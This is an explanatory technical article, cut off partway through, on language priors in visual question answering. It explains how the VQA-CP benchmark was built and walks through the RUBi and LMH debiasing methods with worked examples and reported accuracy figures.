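# Debiased visual question answering: do RUBi, LMH and CSS generalise beyond the VQA-CP benchmark?

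## Language priors in visual question answering and the VQA-CP benchmark

In visual question answering (VQA), an AI system receives an image and a question about it in everyday language, and has to answer the question. The right answer to "What color is the hydrant?" may be "red" for one photograph and "yellow" for another. Research on the task grew quickly after Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, released 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, with ten human answers to each question.

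Many VQA models made little use of the image. Certain answers go with certain question wordings so often that a model can score well by learning those pairings alone. Researchers call the distribution of answers given only the question, as found in the training data, the language prior or language bias. RUBi, LMH and CSS, three training methods from 2019 and 2020, aim to stop models from relying on it. All three sharply raised accuracy on the VQA-CP benchmark, whose test answers follow a different distribution from its training answers. The value of those gains depends on what VQA-CP measures, and therefore on how its designers built it.

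### Answering as a choice from a fixed list

Most VQA models from 2015 to 2020 treated the task as classification. They scored each answer on a fixed list and returned the highest-scoring one, whereas present-day vision-language models generate answers freely. Agrawal and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent answers in their data, which covered 82.67% of all the answers people had given. Such a short list could cover so many answers because people answered with a single word 89% of the time.

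The last layer of the network produces one raw number per candidate, called a logit. Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns a set of logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Three candidates with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ for the correct answer. The loss is 0.41 if the first candidate is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of answer $k$ is $p_k - 1$ if that answer is correct and $p_k$ otherwise, so an example that the network already answers correctly with high confidence barely changes the network.

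This last property helps explain why language priors take hold. If the words "What color is the sky?" already yield "blue" with probability 0.95, the photograph can add almost nothing, and training does little to make the model use it. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, describe the same effect, noting that when the question is informative enough, a model can ignore the image with little increase in training loss.

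VQA accuracy gives an answer full credit if at least three of the ten annotators gave it, and partial credit if one or two did. Papers report the average over all questions and for each of three answer types: yes/no (38% of the questions in the 2015 dataset), number (12%) and other (everything else, such as colours, objects and places). The rule is lenient on yes/no questions, because "yes" and "no" both earn full credit if at least three annotators gave each. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) reported that answering "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71%, where one would hope for about 50%. Part of the excess arises because "yes" is more common than "no" in the data.

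### The UpDn model

Most debiasing work used the bottom-up top-down attention model (UpDn, also written BUTD or UpDown) as its test bed. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) introduced the model in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, and Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017) gave the full recipe in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*.

An object detector with frozen weights first picks out salient regions of the image, either a fixed 36 or a varying number up to 100, and describes each region $i$ by a vector $v_i$ of 2,048 numbers. This is the bottom-up part. A recurrent network processes the question word by word and condenses it into a vector $q$ of 512 numbers. The top-down part then weighs the regions by their relevance to the question:

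$$a_i = w^\top f_a([v_i, q]), \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(a), \qquad \hat v = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $f_a$ is a small learned layer and $w$ a learned vector, and $\hat v$ is a weighted average of the regions. The model transforms the question vector and the averaged image vector, multiplies them element by element, and passes the product to a classifier:

$$h = f_q(q) \circ f_v(\hat v), \qquad \hat s = \sigma(W f_o(h))$$

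The candidate list holds 3,129 answers, namely every correct answer that occurs more than eight times in training. In place of softmax, UpDn applies the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns each logit into a score between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Several answers can therefore be right at once. The training targets $s_k$ are soft as well: an answer that only one or two annotators gave has a target somewhere between 0 and 1. The loss is a binary cross-entropy summed over the candidates,

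$$-\sum_k \left[ s_k \log \hat s_k + (1 - s_k) \log (1 - \hat s_k) \right].$$

Teney and colleagues found this much more effective than a softmax classifier.

UpDn uses the question vector twice, first to set the attention weights and then in the final product. Nothing in the architecture prevents the classifier from relying on $f_q(q)$ and using the image vector only for minor corrections.

### How much the question gives away

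A model could answer many questions in the 2015 data correctly by relying on language priors. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting with "How many". For questions starting with "Do you see a", always answering "yes" without looking at the image gave an accuracy of 87%. One cause is that the people who wrote the questions could see the image, and someone who asks whether there is a clock tower in a picture has usually seen one there.

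A question-only model, which is a VQA network without the image input, measures the strength of the prior directly. On the 2015 dataset such a model scored 48.76%, while the best network with the image scored 57.75%. People who answered without the image scored 40.81%. The question-only model presumably beat them because it had learned the dataset's answer statistics, which they had no way of knowing.

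Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, found signs of the language prior even in models that received the image. When they cut questions off partway, the first half was enough to produce the final answer in 40 to 49% of cases, depending on the model. They also examined 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 images. A model without attention gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 56% of these questions, compared with 42% and 40% for two models with attention. When a model repeated an answer for just over half of the images, its accuracy was higher than its own average. They added that such behaviour is in a sense correct, since the training objective rewards a model for capturing the statistics of its data.

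### Paired images in VQA v2

Goyal and colleagues tried to weaken the language prior by changing the dataset. For each image and question in the 2015 dataset, they showed a crowd worker the 24 most similar images and asked for one where the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs and became the standard for the task. Most of its questions are paired with two similar images that have different answers, so the correct answer can't be determined from the question alone.

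Balancing raised the entropy of the answers within a question type, a measure of how evenly they are spread, by 56% on average. Questions are sorted into 65 types by their opening words, such as "what color is the". A question-only model that had scored 48.21% on the original validation set scored 43.01% when Goyal and colleagues trained and tested it on the balanced data, and 44.26% on the official test set. *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering* (2023) later measured 45.09%.

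These scores are still high for a model that never sees the image, for several reasons. A question-only model gives the same answer to both images of a pair and can be right about one of them, so even perfect pairing would allow it up to 50%. The pairing was also far from perfect. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image among the 24. These were often the most predictable questions, such as the colour of a banana, because photographs that would change the answer are hard to find. In about 9% of cases, the new annotators' majority answer matched the old one. The procedure also required only that each answer change, not that the answers to a question type be evenly distributed, and "baseball" and "tennis" remained the most common answers to sports questions, though by a smaller margin.

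Models with access to the image improved somewhat on paired data. After training on the original dataset, one attention model answered both halves of a pair correctly 13.5% of the time and gave identical answers to both halves 59.9% of the time. After training on VQA v2, it answered both correctly 17.7% of the time but still gave identical answers 49.4% of the time.

Any language prior that remained in VQA v2 was the same in training and validation, because both splits come from the same pool of data. A model that memorised this prior could gain accuracy from it at test time.

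### How the designers constructed VQA-CP

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that advantage by dividing the existing questions differently, so that the answers to each question type differ between training and test. They called the result VQA under Changing Priors (VQA-CP), and made VQA-CP v1 from the 2015 dataset and VQA-CP v2 from VQA v2.

1. Merge the training and validation sets. The official test set was no use for this, since its answers are not public.
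2. Group the questions by question type and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" and "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white" fall into one group. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "black" falls into another.
3. Go through the groups one at a time and put the current group into the test set, unless it is already in the training set.
4. After each such step, list the words that occur in the test groups' question types and answers but not yet in any training group. From the groups still unassigned, move the one that covers most of these words into the training set.
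5. Stop when the test set holds about a third of the data, and give all remaining groups to training.

Step 3 changes the prior by moving whole groups, so that all questions of a given type with a given answer end up in the same set. Step 4 keeps the test fair, since a model should not fail merely because a word was missing from its training data. In VQA-CP v2, the training questions contain 99.01% of the distinct content words in the test questions, and the 1,000 most frequent training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers. The training set has about 438,000 questions on 121,000 images, and the test set has about 220,000 questions on 98,000 images. There are only about 123,000 source images, so most must appear in both sets, with different questions or answers.

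A small example with invented counts shows the effect. Take 1,000 questions of the type "what sport is". The loop begins with the group "baseball" and puts it into the test set. The uncovered words are now "what", "sport", "is" and "baseball". The group "tennis" shares the first three, so it goes to training. The word "baseball" may get its cover later from another question type, for instance through "What is the boy playing?". Once every group has a place, the division might look like this:

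| Answer | All questions | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseball | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| tennis | 270 | 270 | 0 |
| surfing | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| skateboarding | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| skiing | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| frisbee | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| soccer | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 360 |

A model that always answers "tennis" would score about 27% on both training and test questions under a random split. Under this split, it scores 42% in training and 0% in the test, where five in six answers are "baseball". In the real VQA-CP v2, "tennis" is also the most common answer to sports questions in training, and "baseball" is the most common in the test.

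The effect is stronger for yes/no questions because each question type has only two main answers to divide between the training and test sets. If the "yes" group goes to the test set, the matching "no" group shares nearly all the uncovered words and will usually go to training. In VQA-CP v1, the usual answer to questions starting with "Is there a" is "no" in training, but the correct answer in the test set is "yes". Every model Agrawal and colleagues tried lost around 70% on that question type.

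The separation is not entirely complete, because annotators disagree and minority answers earn partial credit. Always giving the most frequent training answer for each question type scores 32.06% on VQA v2 and still scores 8.76% on VQA-CP v2.

VQA-CP's designers left the photographs alone because they wanted to test reliance on priors, not the ability to cope with unfamiliar images. They reasoned that a model which answers for the right reasons should recognise a black object as black even if "white" was the usual training answer. They intended a good score to be a sign of grounding, meaning that the model bases its answer on the relevant part of the image. A model that repeats the training prior is bound to do badly. It is less certain that a model which does well must be grounded, because the test frequencies are close to the inverse of the training frequencies and the benchmark has no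 validation set. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) criticised both features.

### How far accuracy fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained existing models from scratch on VQA-CP v2 and compared them with copies trained and tested on VQA v2. Their models included Stacked Attention Networks (SAN), a widely used design that attends to the image in two passes, and Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (MCB), which had won the 2016 VQA Challenge. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported the UpDn figures a year later. Each cell of the table gives the percentage accuracy on the VQA v2 validation set, followed by that on the VQA-CP v2 test set.

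| Model | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | 43.01 → 15.95 | 67.95 → 35.09 | 30.97 → 11.63 | 27.20 → 7.11 |
| SAN | 52.02 → 24.96 | 68.89 → 38.35 | 34.55 → 11.14 | 43.80 → 21.74 |
| MCB | 59.71 → 36.33 | 77.91 → 41.01 | 37.47 → 11.96 | 51.76 → 40.57 |
| UpDn | 63.48 → 39.74 | 81.18 → 42.27 | 42.14 → 11.93 | 55.66 → 46.05 |

A shortage of data cannot explain the drops, because the two training sets are almost equal in size (about 443,000 questions in VQA v2). On number questions, all four models score between 11 and 12%, so access to the image made practically no difference. On yes/no questions, the models with the image do only slightly better than the blind model, and all four score well below chance. The models differ more on "other" questions, where UpDn loses fewer than 10 points and SAN loses 22. This suggests that better image features did reduce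 dependence on the prior, at least for questions with many possible answers.

All these scores are old. By 2023 a large pretrained transformer had reached 84.03% on the VQA v2 test set, according to *Visual Question Answering*, a survey by de Faria, Bastos and colleagues (2023). The UpDn row still matters because most debiasing methods measured their gains against that baseline. VQA v2 also remained the usual in-domain test, with test data distributed like the training data, and was usually paired with VQA-CP as the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, whose test data is deliberately distributed differently. *Robust Visual Question Answering*, a 2023 survey, still called them the most commonly used.

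### First attempts at a remedy

Along with the benchmark, Agrawal and colleagues proposed Grounded VQA (GVQA), a model built on SAN. One component recognises visual concepts in the image, and it receives the question only after a simple rule has removed the opening words that mark the question type. A separate component receives the full question but no image, and predicts the kind of answer needed, such as a colour or a sport. GVQA then answers with a recognised concept of that kind. For yes/no questions, it extracts a concept from the question, such as "shorts" from "Is the person wearing shorts?", and checks whether it appears in the image.

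GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, against SAN's 24.96%. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where GVQA scored 57.99% and SAN 38.35%. On "other" questions, the scores were 22.14% and 21.74%. On VQA v2, where the prior still helps, GVQA did worse than SAN, with 48.24% against 52.02%. To check that the VQA-CP result did not depend on the split, Agrawal and colleagues also tested both models on three more splits made with different random seeds. GVQA beat SAN on all four, by 7.14 points on average, but its score ranged from 28.99% to 33.78%. Because scores can vary by almost five points between splits, a difference of one or two points between methods on the official split should be read with caution.

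GVQA needed a special architecture and training in several stages. Ramakrishnan and colleagues kept the existing models and changed only the training. They attached a question-only network to the model's question vector and trained the two against each other, so that the vector would carry less information about the answer. They also added a term that rewards the model for becoming more certain once it has the image. With both additions, UpDn's overall accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose only from 39.74 to 41.17%. Its accuracy rose from 42.27 to 65.49% on yes/no questions but fell from 46.05 to 35.48% on "other" questions.

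## RUBi: reducing the training signal from questions answerable without the image

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019), short for "reducing unimodal biases", reuses the question-only network from the adversarial method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The earlier method uses this network to remove information from the question vector, whereas RUBi uses it to control how much the main model, which takes both the image and the question as input, learns from each training example. The main model learns little from an example if the question alone is enough to predict the answer, and more if it isn't.

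### The adversarial method and its side effects

Let $L_{VQA}$ be the main model's usual loss and $L_Q$ the loss of the question-only network. Let $H_{VQA}$ and $H_Q$ be the entropies of their predictions. The question-only network minimises $L_Q$, while the main model minimises

$$L_{VQA} - \lambda_Q L_Q - \lambda_H (H_Q - H_{VQA}).$$

The second term trains the two networks adversarially, and the third rewards certainty gained from the image. Both terms act only on the question encoder, so the rest of the main model trains on $L_{VQA}$ alone. In practice, the encoder receives the gradient of $L_Q$ with its sign reversed.

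Adversarial training removed information from the question vectors. A question-only network given the vectors of an ordinary SAN model scored 24.84% on the VQA-CP v2 training set, but only 13.85% when given those of an adversarially trained one. But some of that information was useful. Ramakrishnan and colleagues noted that a large $\lambda_Q$ can remove even the information that a "what color" question calls for a colour.

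In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) found further side effects when they applied the adversary, without the entropy term, to another implementation of UpDn. The adversary made the gradients so noisy that accuracy on VQA-CP v2 fell from 38.80 to 36.33%. When they phased it in, accuracy rose to 42.33%, but accuracy on held-out training data still dropped from 67.76 to 56.90%. On VQA-CP v1, yes/no accuracy rose by 35 points, but accuracy on "other" questions fell by almost 16 points, and one of their models answered "beach" when asked which animal was in the picture.

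RUBi changes the loss on the answer, and so affects all the trainable parts of the main model. It has no term that penalises information in the question vector.

### One training step

For an image, a question and a correct answer $a$, a training step runs as follows.

1. The main model computes a logit $z_k$ for each of 3,000 candidate answers.
2. The question-only branch takes the main model's question vector and passes it through a three-layer network, which gives one number $u_k$ per candidate. A sigmoid turns these numbers into a mask with values between 0 and 1: $m_k = \sigma(u_k)$.
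3. The mask multiplies the logits, and the main loss is the cross-entropy of the result:
$$\tilde z_k = z_k\, m_k, \qquad L_{QM} = -\log \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde z)_a$$
4. One more linear layer $c$ turns the numbers $u_k$ into the branch's own prediction, which has its own loss:
$$L_{QO} = -\log \mathrm{softmax}(c(u))_a$$
5. The optimiser minimises the sum of the two, $L_{RUBi} = L_{QM} + L_{QO}$.

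The main loss $L_{QM}$ trains the main model and, through the mask, the three-layer network. The question-only loss $L_{QO}$ trains only the three-layer network and the final linear layer. Its gradient does not reach the question encoder, which would otherwise learn to predict answers from the question alone. The code that Cadene and Dancette (2019) released blocks more gradients than the paper describes. It sets to zero every gradient from the question-only branch to the encoder, including the gradient of $L_{QM}$ that comes through the mask, so the encoder learns only through the main model.

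At test time the branch is gone, and the model returns the answer with the highest unmasked logit $z_k$.

### The banana example

The paper illustrates the mask with the question "What color is the banana?". Most bananas in the training data are yellow, so the branch gives "yellow" a mask value of 0.8 and the other colours lower values. The paper then compares the loss with and without the mask for two photographs. The losses follow from the probabilities by $-\log p$, with the natural logarithm:

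| | Yellow banana | Green banana |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer, without mask | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the correct answer, with mask | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Loss without mask | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Loss with mask | 0.06 | 1.20 |

The mask favours the answer "yellow", so the loss falls almost to zero for the yellow banana, where that answer is correct, and grows for the green one, where it is wrong.

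The illustration shows probabilities, but the formula and the code apply the mask to logits, which can change the outcome. For example, if "yellow" has a logit of 5.08 and two other candidates have logits of 3, the probability of "yellow" is 0.80. A mask of 0.8 for "yellow" and 0.2 for the others changes the logits to 4.06, 0.6 and 0.6, and the probability rises to 0.94, as in the paper. Subtracting 5.08 from all three original logits leaves the unmasked probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. But the same mask then changes 0, −2.08 and −2.08 to 0, −0.42 and −0.42, so the probability of "yellow" falls to 0.43 and the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.84. The mask works as described only if the competing answers have sufficiently positive logits. This may well happen, since training adjusts the main model and the mask together, but the formula doesn't guarantee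 it.

The mask also scales the gradient for each answer. By the chain rule, the derivative of the main loss with respect to $z_k$ is $m_k(\tilde p_k - 1)$ for the correct answer and $m_k \tilde p_k$ for any other, where $\tilde p$ is the masked probability. Suppose "yellow" and "green" are the only candidates, with mask values of 0.8 and 0.2. For the yellow banana, the upward pull on "yellow" shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. For the green banana, the downward push on "yellow" grows from 0.50 to 0.56, but the upward pull on "green" shrinks from 0.50 to 0.14. Although the green banana gains weight relative to the yellow one, the model mostly learns from it to avoid "yellow", and much less to answer "green". Avoiding "yellow" is enough when there are only two possible answers, but not when there are a dozen colours.

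### Results on VQA-CP v2

Cadene and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a fast model of their own, which later papers call S-MRL, but they also tried RUBi on SAN and UpDn. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set without RUBi, then with RUBi.

| Main model | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL | 38.46 → 47.11 | 42.85 → 68.65 | 12.81 → 20.28 | 43.20 → 43.18 |
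| SAN | 24.96 → 37.63 | 38.35 → 59.49 | 11.14 → 13.71 | 21.74 → 32.74 |
| UpDn | 39.74 → 44.23 | 42.27 → 67.05 | 11.93 → 17.48 | 46.05 → 39.61 |

The S-MRL scores are averages over five random seeds. RUBi's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.51 points, so random variation between training runs can't explain its 8.65-point gain. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison, from the adversarial method on UpDn, was almost six points lower.

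Accuracy did not change on "other" questions, which make up more than half of the test set and have the widest choice of answers. The scores in the table imply that about 29% of the test set is yes/no questions, so yes/no questions account for roughly 7.5 of the 8.65 points gained. On UpDn, accuracy on "other" questions fell by more than six points, which cancelled almost half of the gain from the other two types. On VQA-CP v1 it fell further, from 43.00 to 32.13%.

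SAN is the only model in the table that improved on "other" questions, and its baseline may be too low. Cadene and colleagues took the baseline's overall accuracy, 24.96%, from earlier work. *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) retrained plain SAN with the RUBi team's implementation and image features, and the model scored 33.18% overall and 36.10% on "other" questions. Its "other" score is higher than SAN's with RUBi.

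Cadene and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, sampling the training questions so that all answers to a question type appear equally often. This raised S-MRL's overall accuracy to 42.11% and its yes/no accuracy to 61.55%. Flattening the training prior therefore accounts for much of RUBi's gain on yes/no questions. RUBi still did better than resampling on all three answer types, including "other", where resampling lowered accuracy by almost three points.

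RUBi's accuracy depends heavily on the details of the method. Replacing the sigmoid with a function that has no upper limit (a ReLU) lowered accuracy by 7.09 points, and adding the branch's output to the logits instead of multiplying lowered it by even more. Without the question-only loss $L_{QO}$, UpDn scored 39.47%, slightly below plain UpDn, whereas S-MRL lost only about a point. VQA-CP has no validation set, so it is hard to know how far such choices are fitted to the test set. Cadene and colleagues trained "until convergence" for that reason, and the released code compares runs by their best score on the test data.

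### The cost on VQA v2

RUBi slightly lowered accuracy on VQA v2. For S-MRL, Cadene and colleagues report a drop from 63.10% to 61.16% on the validation set and from 64.75% to 63.18% on the test-dev set. They don't report VQA v2 results for UpDn with RUBi, but Le, Le and colleagues (2022) later measured 62.7% for that combination, against 63.3% for plain UpDn, in *Guiding Visual Question Answering with Attention Priors*.

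A small drop in accuracy is expected from a model that relies less on the prior, because the prior is useful on this dataset. The drop is also far smaller than the one Grand and Belinkov saw with the adversary, where accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 63.27% to 51.92%.

### Comparison with human attention

Models that rely more on the image because of RUBi might also attend to more relevant parts of it. Cadene and colleagues tested this on VQA-HAT, a set of maps showing which image regions people found relevant for answering a question. They trained each model on the original 2015 dataset and computed the rank correlation between its attention and the human maps. A value of 0 means no relation, and maps from different people correlate with each other at 0.623.

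| Main model | Without RUBi | With RUBi |
|---|---|---|
| S-MRL | 0.431 | 0.443 |
| SAN | 0.191 | 0.210 |
| UpDn | 0.449 | 0.446 |

The changes are tiny, and for UpDn the correlation fell. The test is only partly comparable with the accuracy results, because these models were not trained on VQA-CP. A model can also attend to the right region without using that information in its answer. Even so, the numbers give little support to the claim that RUBi improves grounding, and Cadene and colleagues called them early results.

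One of their examples is hard to interpret for the same reason. The question "Is this person skiing?" usually has the answer "yes" in the VQA-CP training set and "no" in the test set. The baseline almost always answered "yes", while RUBi answered "no" 80% of the time. For the photograph in the paper, both models attended most to the person's shoes. Cadene and colleagues suggest that RUBi detected that the skis were missing, but a model that had only learned to avoid "yes" would also answer "no".

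### Which examples RUBi treats as worth learning from

RUBi assumes that an example teaches a model little about using images if the question alone predicts its answer. This is plausible for a model that would otherwise rely only on the question. But a photograph of a yellow banana can also help a model learn to recognise yellow, and RUBi reduces that learning along with the influence of the prior. It also gives more weight to any example whose answer is unusual for its question. Some of these are green bananas, and some are presumably annotation errors or questions that nobody could answer from the photograph. The question-only branch can't distinguish between them because it doesn't receive the image. For the same reason, it can't detect shortcuts that combine a word in the question with an object in the picture.

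The branch also cannot separate a harmful prior from ordinary understanding of the question, such as the fact that a "what color" question calls for a colour. During training, the mask can supply this knowledge by suppressing every answer that isn't a colour, so the main model has less need to learn it, but the mask is removed at test time. *Counterfactual VQA* found errors that fit this account. RUBi often answered "what kind" questions with "none", and it tended to answer "yes" or "no" to "is this" questions about whether something was large or small.

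*Counterfactual VQA* proposed keeping the branch at test time and choosing the answer with the highest value of $(z_k - c)\,m_k$, where $c$ is a single learned number. With no other change to RUBi, accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 47.11 to 54.69%. Yes/no accuracy rose from 68.65 to 89.90%, while accuracy on "other" questions fell from 43.18 to 42.01%. One possible reason is that when $z_k$ is below $c$, the bracket is negative and a higher mask value lowers the score, so the rule penalises an answer for being common in training. On VQA-CP, such a penalty raises accuracy whether or not the model has understood the image. The new yes/no score is well above the 81% that plain UpDn reaches on VQA v2, where the prior helps the model.

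## LMH: training alongside a model of the known bias

RUBi trains its question-only branch together with the main model. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) instead first train a bias-only model, a simple predictor meant to capture only the language prior. They then freeze it and train the main model in an ensemble with it, so that the loss depends on the two models' combined prediction. The main model therefore gains little by learning a pattern that the bias-only model already captures. At test time, the main model answers alone.

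Clark and colleagues tried several ways of combining the predictions. Their final version is LMH, short for "Learned-Mixin +H", where H is the usual symbol for entropy.

### The bias-only model

For VQA-CP, the bias-only model receives only the question type. For both "What color is the banana?" and "What color is the sky?", its prediction is roughly the frequency of each answer among training questions that begin "what color is the". RUBi's branch receives the whole question and can learn that bananas are usually yellow.

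This choice of input uses knowledge about the test. Clark and colleagues looked for features whose relation to the answer differs between training and test data, and VQA-CP's designers had split the data by question type. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the method is for cases where someone has already identified the bias. A good score on VQA-CP therefore can't show how well the method would work against a bias that nobody has noticed.

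### Multiplying the two predictions

Let $p_k$ be the main model's probability for answer $k$ and $b_k$ the bias-only model's. The simplest ensemble, which Clark and colleagues call Bias Product, multiplies them and rescales the result so that it adds up to one:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b), \qquad \text{so} \quad \hat p_k \propto p_k\, b_k$$

This is a product of experts, an older technique for combining probability models. Its justification starts by splitting an example $x$ into the biased feature $x^b$, here the question type, and everything else, $x^{-b}$. For an answer $c$,

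$$p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\, p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b}) \;=\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\, p(x^b \mid c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\, \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}.$$

The first and last steps are Bayes' rule. The middle step assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the answer is known, the rest of the example carries no further information about the question type. The bias-only model supplies $p(c \mid x^b)$, so for the product to match $p(c \mid x)$, the main model must supply $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, the probability of the answer given the example without the biased feature. The main model can't usually be trained to do this directly, because there is usually no way to delete the bias from an example and keep the rest. Clark and colleagues leave out the factor $p(c)$. For VQA, they do this because they also want to remove the general preference for common answers.

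The banana example shows how this differs from RUBi's mask. Suppose again that "yellow" and "green" are the only candidates and that the bias-only model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. If the main model gives "yellow" 0.8 for the yellow banana, the product gives it 0.94, and the upward pull on "yellow" shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06, much as with RUBi. If the main model is undecided at 0.5 for the green banana, the product gives "green" only 0.2, and the upward pull on "green" grows from 0.50 to 0.80, whereas RUBi's mask reduced it to 0.14. Adding a constant to all of the main model's logits does not change the product, though it can change the effect of RUBi's mask.

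UpDn scores each candidate answer separately with a sigmoid, so Clark and colleagues treat each one as a separate right-or-wrong decision. The ensemble adds the log-odds of the two models. Because the bias-only model sometimes gives an answer a probability of zero, they add a small learned amount to its probabilities, which brings its odds closer to even.

### A test in which the product over-corrects

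Conditional independence is a strong assumption. To see what happens when it fails, Clark and colleagues planted artificial biases in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They put a token, "0", "1" or "2", in front of the second sentence and gave the bias-only model nothing but this token. In the test data the token is random. They made three versions:

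- In "Indicator", the token matches the correct class 80% of the time.
- In "Excluder", it matches only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one of the classes.
- In "Dependent", another token at the end of the sentence reveals whether the first one is reliable. In 80% of the examples, the first token matches the class with 90% probability and the end token is "0". In the remaining 20%, the first token is random and the end token is "1". The bias-only model doesn't see the end token, but the main model does.

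The table gives percentage accuracy on the test data with random tokens. "Reweighting" is a baseline without an ensemble that multiplies each example's loss by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct class. The last row shows a model trained on random tokens, so its accuracy is the best one could hope for.

| Method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 69.36 | 68.06 | 63.23 |
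| Reweighting | 75.44 | 70.36 | 69.81 |
| Bias Product | 76.27 | 77.33 | 71.85 |
| Learned-Mixin | 76.29 | 77.80 | 75.75 |
| LMH | 76.77 | 77.90 | 75.79 |
| Trained on random tokens | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.86 |

Reweighting does poorly on Excluder because the bias-only model gives the correct class a probability of about 50% on almost every example, which makes the weights nearly equal. The product avoids this problem but does worse on Dependent. When the end token is "1", the bias-only model still strongly favours the class indicated by the first token, although that token is random. The product can fit these examples only if the main model compensates by giving that class a lower probability. Clark and colleagues found that the main model gave it an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%. The main model had learned to offset the bias-only model's errors, so its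 predictions were skewed against that class when it was used alone at test time.

### Learned-Mixin and the entropy penalty

Learned-Mixin lets the main model set the strength of the bias for each example:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x) \log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,w^\top h}\big)$$

Here $h$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a learned vector. The formula keeps $g$ positive, so the ensemble can't reverse the bias by giving it a negative weight. With $g = 1$ the method is the plain product, and as $g$ approaches 0 the bias-only model stops affecting the ensemble. On the Dependent data, Learned-Mixin set $g$ to 0.00 where the first token was random and to 1.91 on average elsewhere. It gave the class indicated by a random token 34.5%, close to the ideal 33%.

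Learned-Mixin can leave the bias in place because the main model can learn the prior itself and set $g$ to zero. This fits the training data just as well. It happened on Adversarial SQuAD, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage with a misleading sentence added. The average $g$ was 0.13, and Learned-Mixin scored 42.25, slightly below the 42.54 of the model without debiasing.

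LMH adds a penalty to the loss to prevent this:

$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x) \log b)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ is highest at $g = 0$, where the scaled bias is uniform. Raising $g$ sharpens the bias and lowers the penalty, so the penalty makes the ensemble use the bias-only model's predictions. On Adversarial SQuAD, the average $g$ rose to 5.16 and the score to 51.84.

### How the weight can invert the prior

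The penalty rewards a larger $g$ whether or not the prior has already gone. A small example, derived from the formulas and not from an experiment, shows the consequence. Suppose that 90% of the training answers to some type of yes/no question are "yes", and that the images tell the model nothing. The bias-only model gives "yes" 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. The cross-entropy is lowest when the ensemble also gives 0.9. The ensemble's odds are the main model's odds times $9^g$, so the best fit requires

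$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot 9^{g} = 9, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = 9^{\,1-g}.$$

| $g$ | Main model's odds for "yes" | Main model's probability of "yes" | Cross-entropy of the ensemble | Entropy of the scaled bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

At $g = 0$ the main model keeps the prior, at $g = 1$ it has lost it, and at $g = 2$ it has the prior inverted. The cross-entropy is the same in every row, so fitting the data gives no reason to prefer one over another. The entropy penalty is lowest in the last row. It still pushes $g$ upward past 1, and the push weakens only as the entropy approaches zero.

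A model with an inverted prior still uses the image. Suppose an image is $r$ times as likely to occur with the answer "yes" as with "no". If conditional independence holds, the main model's odds become $r \cdot 9^{1-g}$. With $g = 1$, its answer depends only on the image. With $g = 2$, it answers "yes" only if the image favours "yes" by more than 9 to 1, so it still answers correctly when the image is clear but gives the answer that was rare in training when the image is ambiguous. On a test set with exactly reversed frequencies, where only 10% of the answers are "yes", $r/9$ gives the correct odds. A model trained this way would therefore be ideally suited to that test but would do badly on one that resembles the training data.

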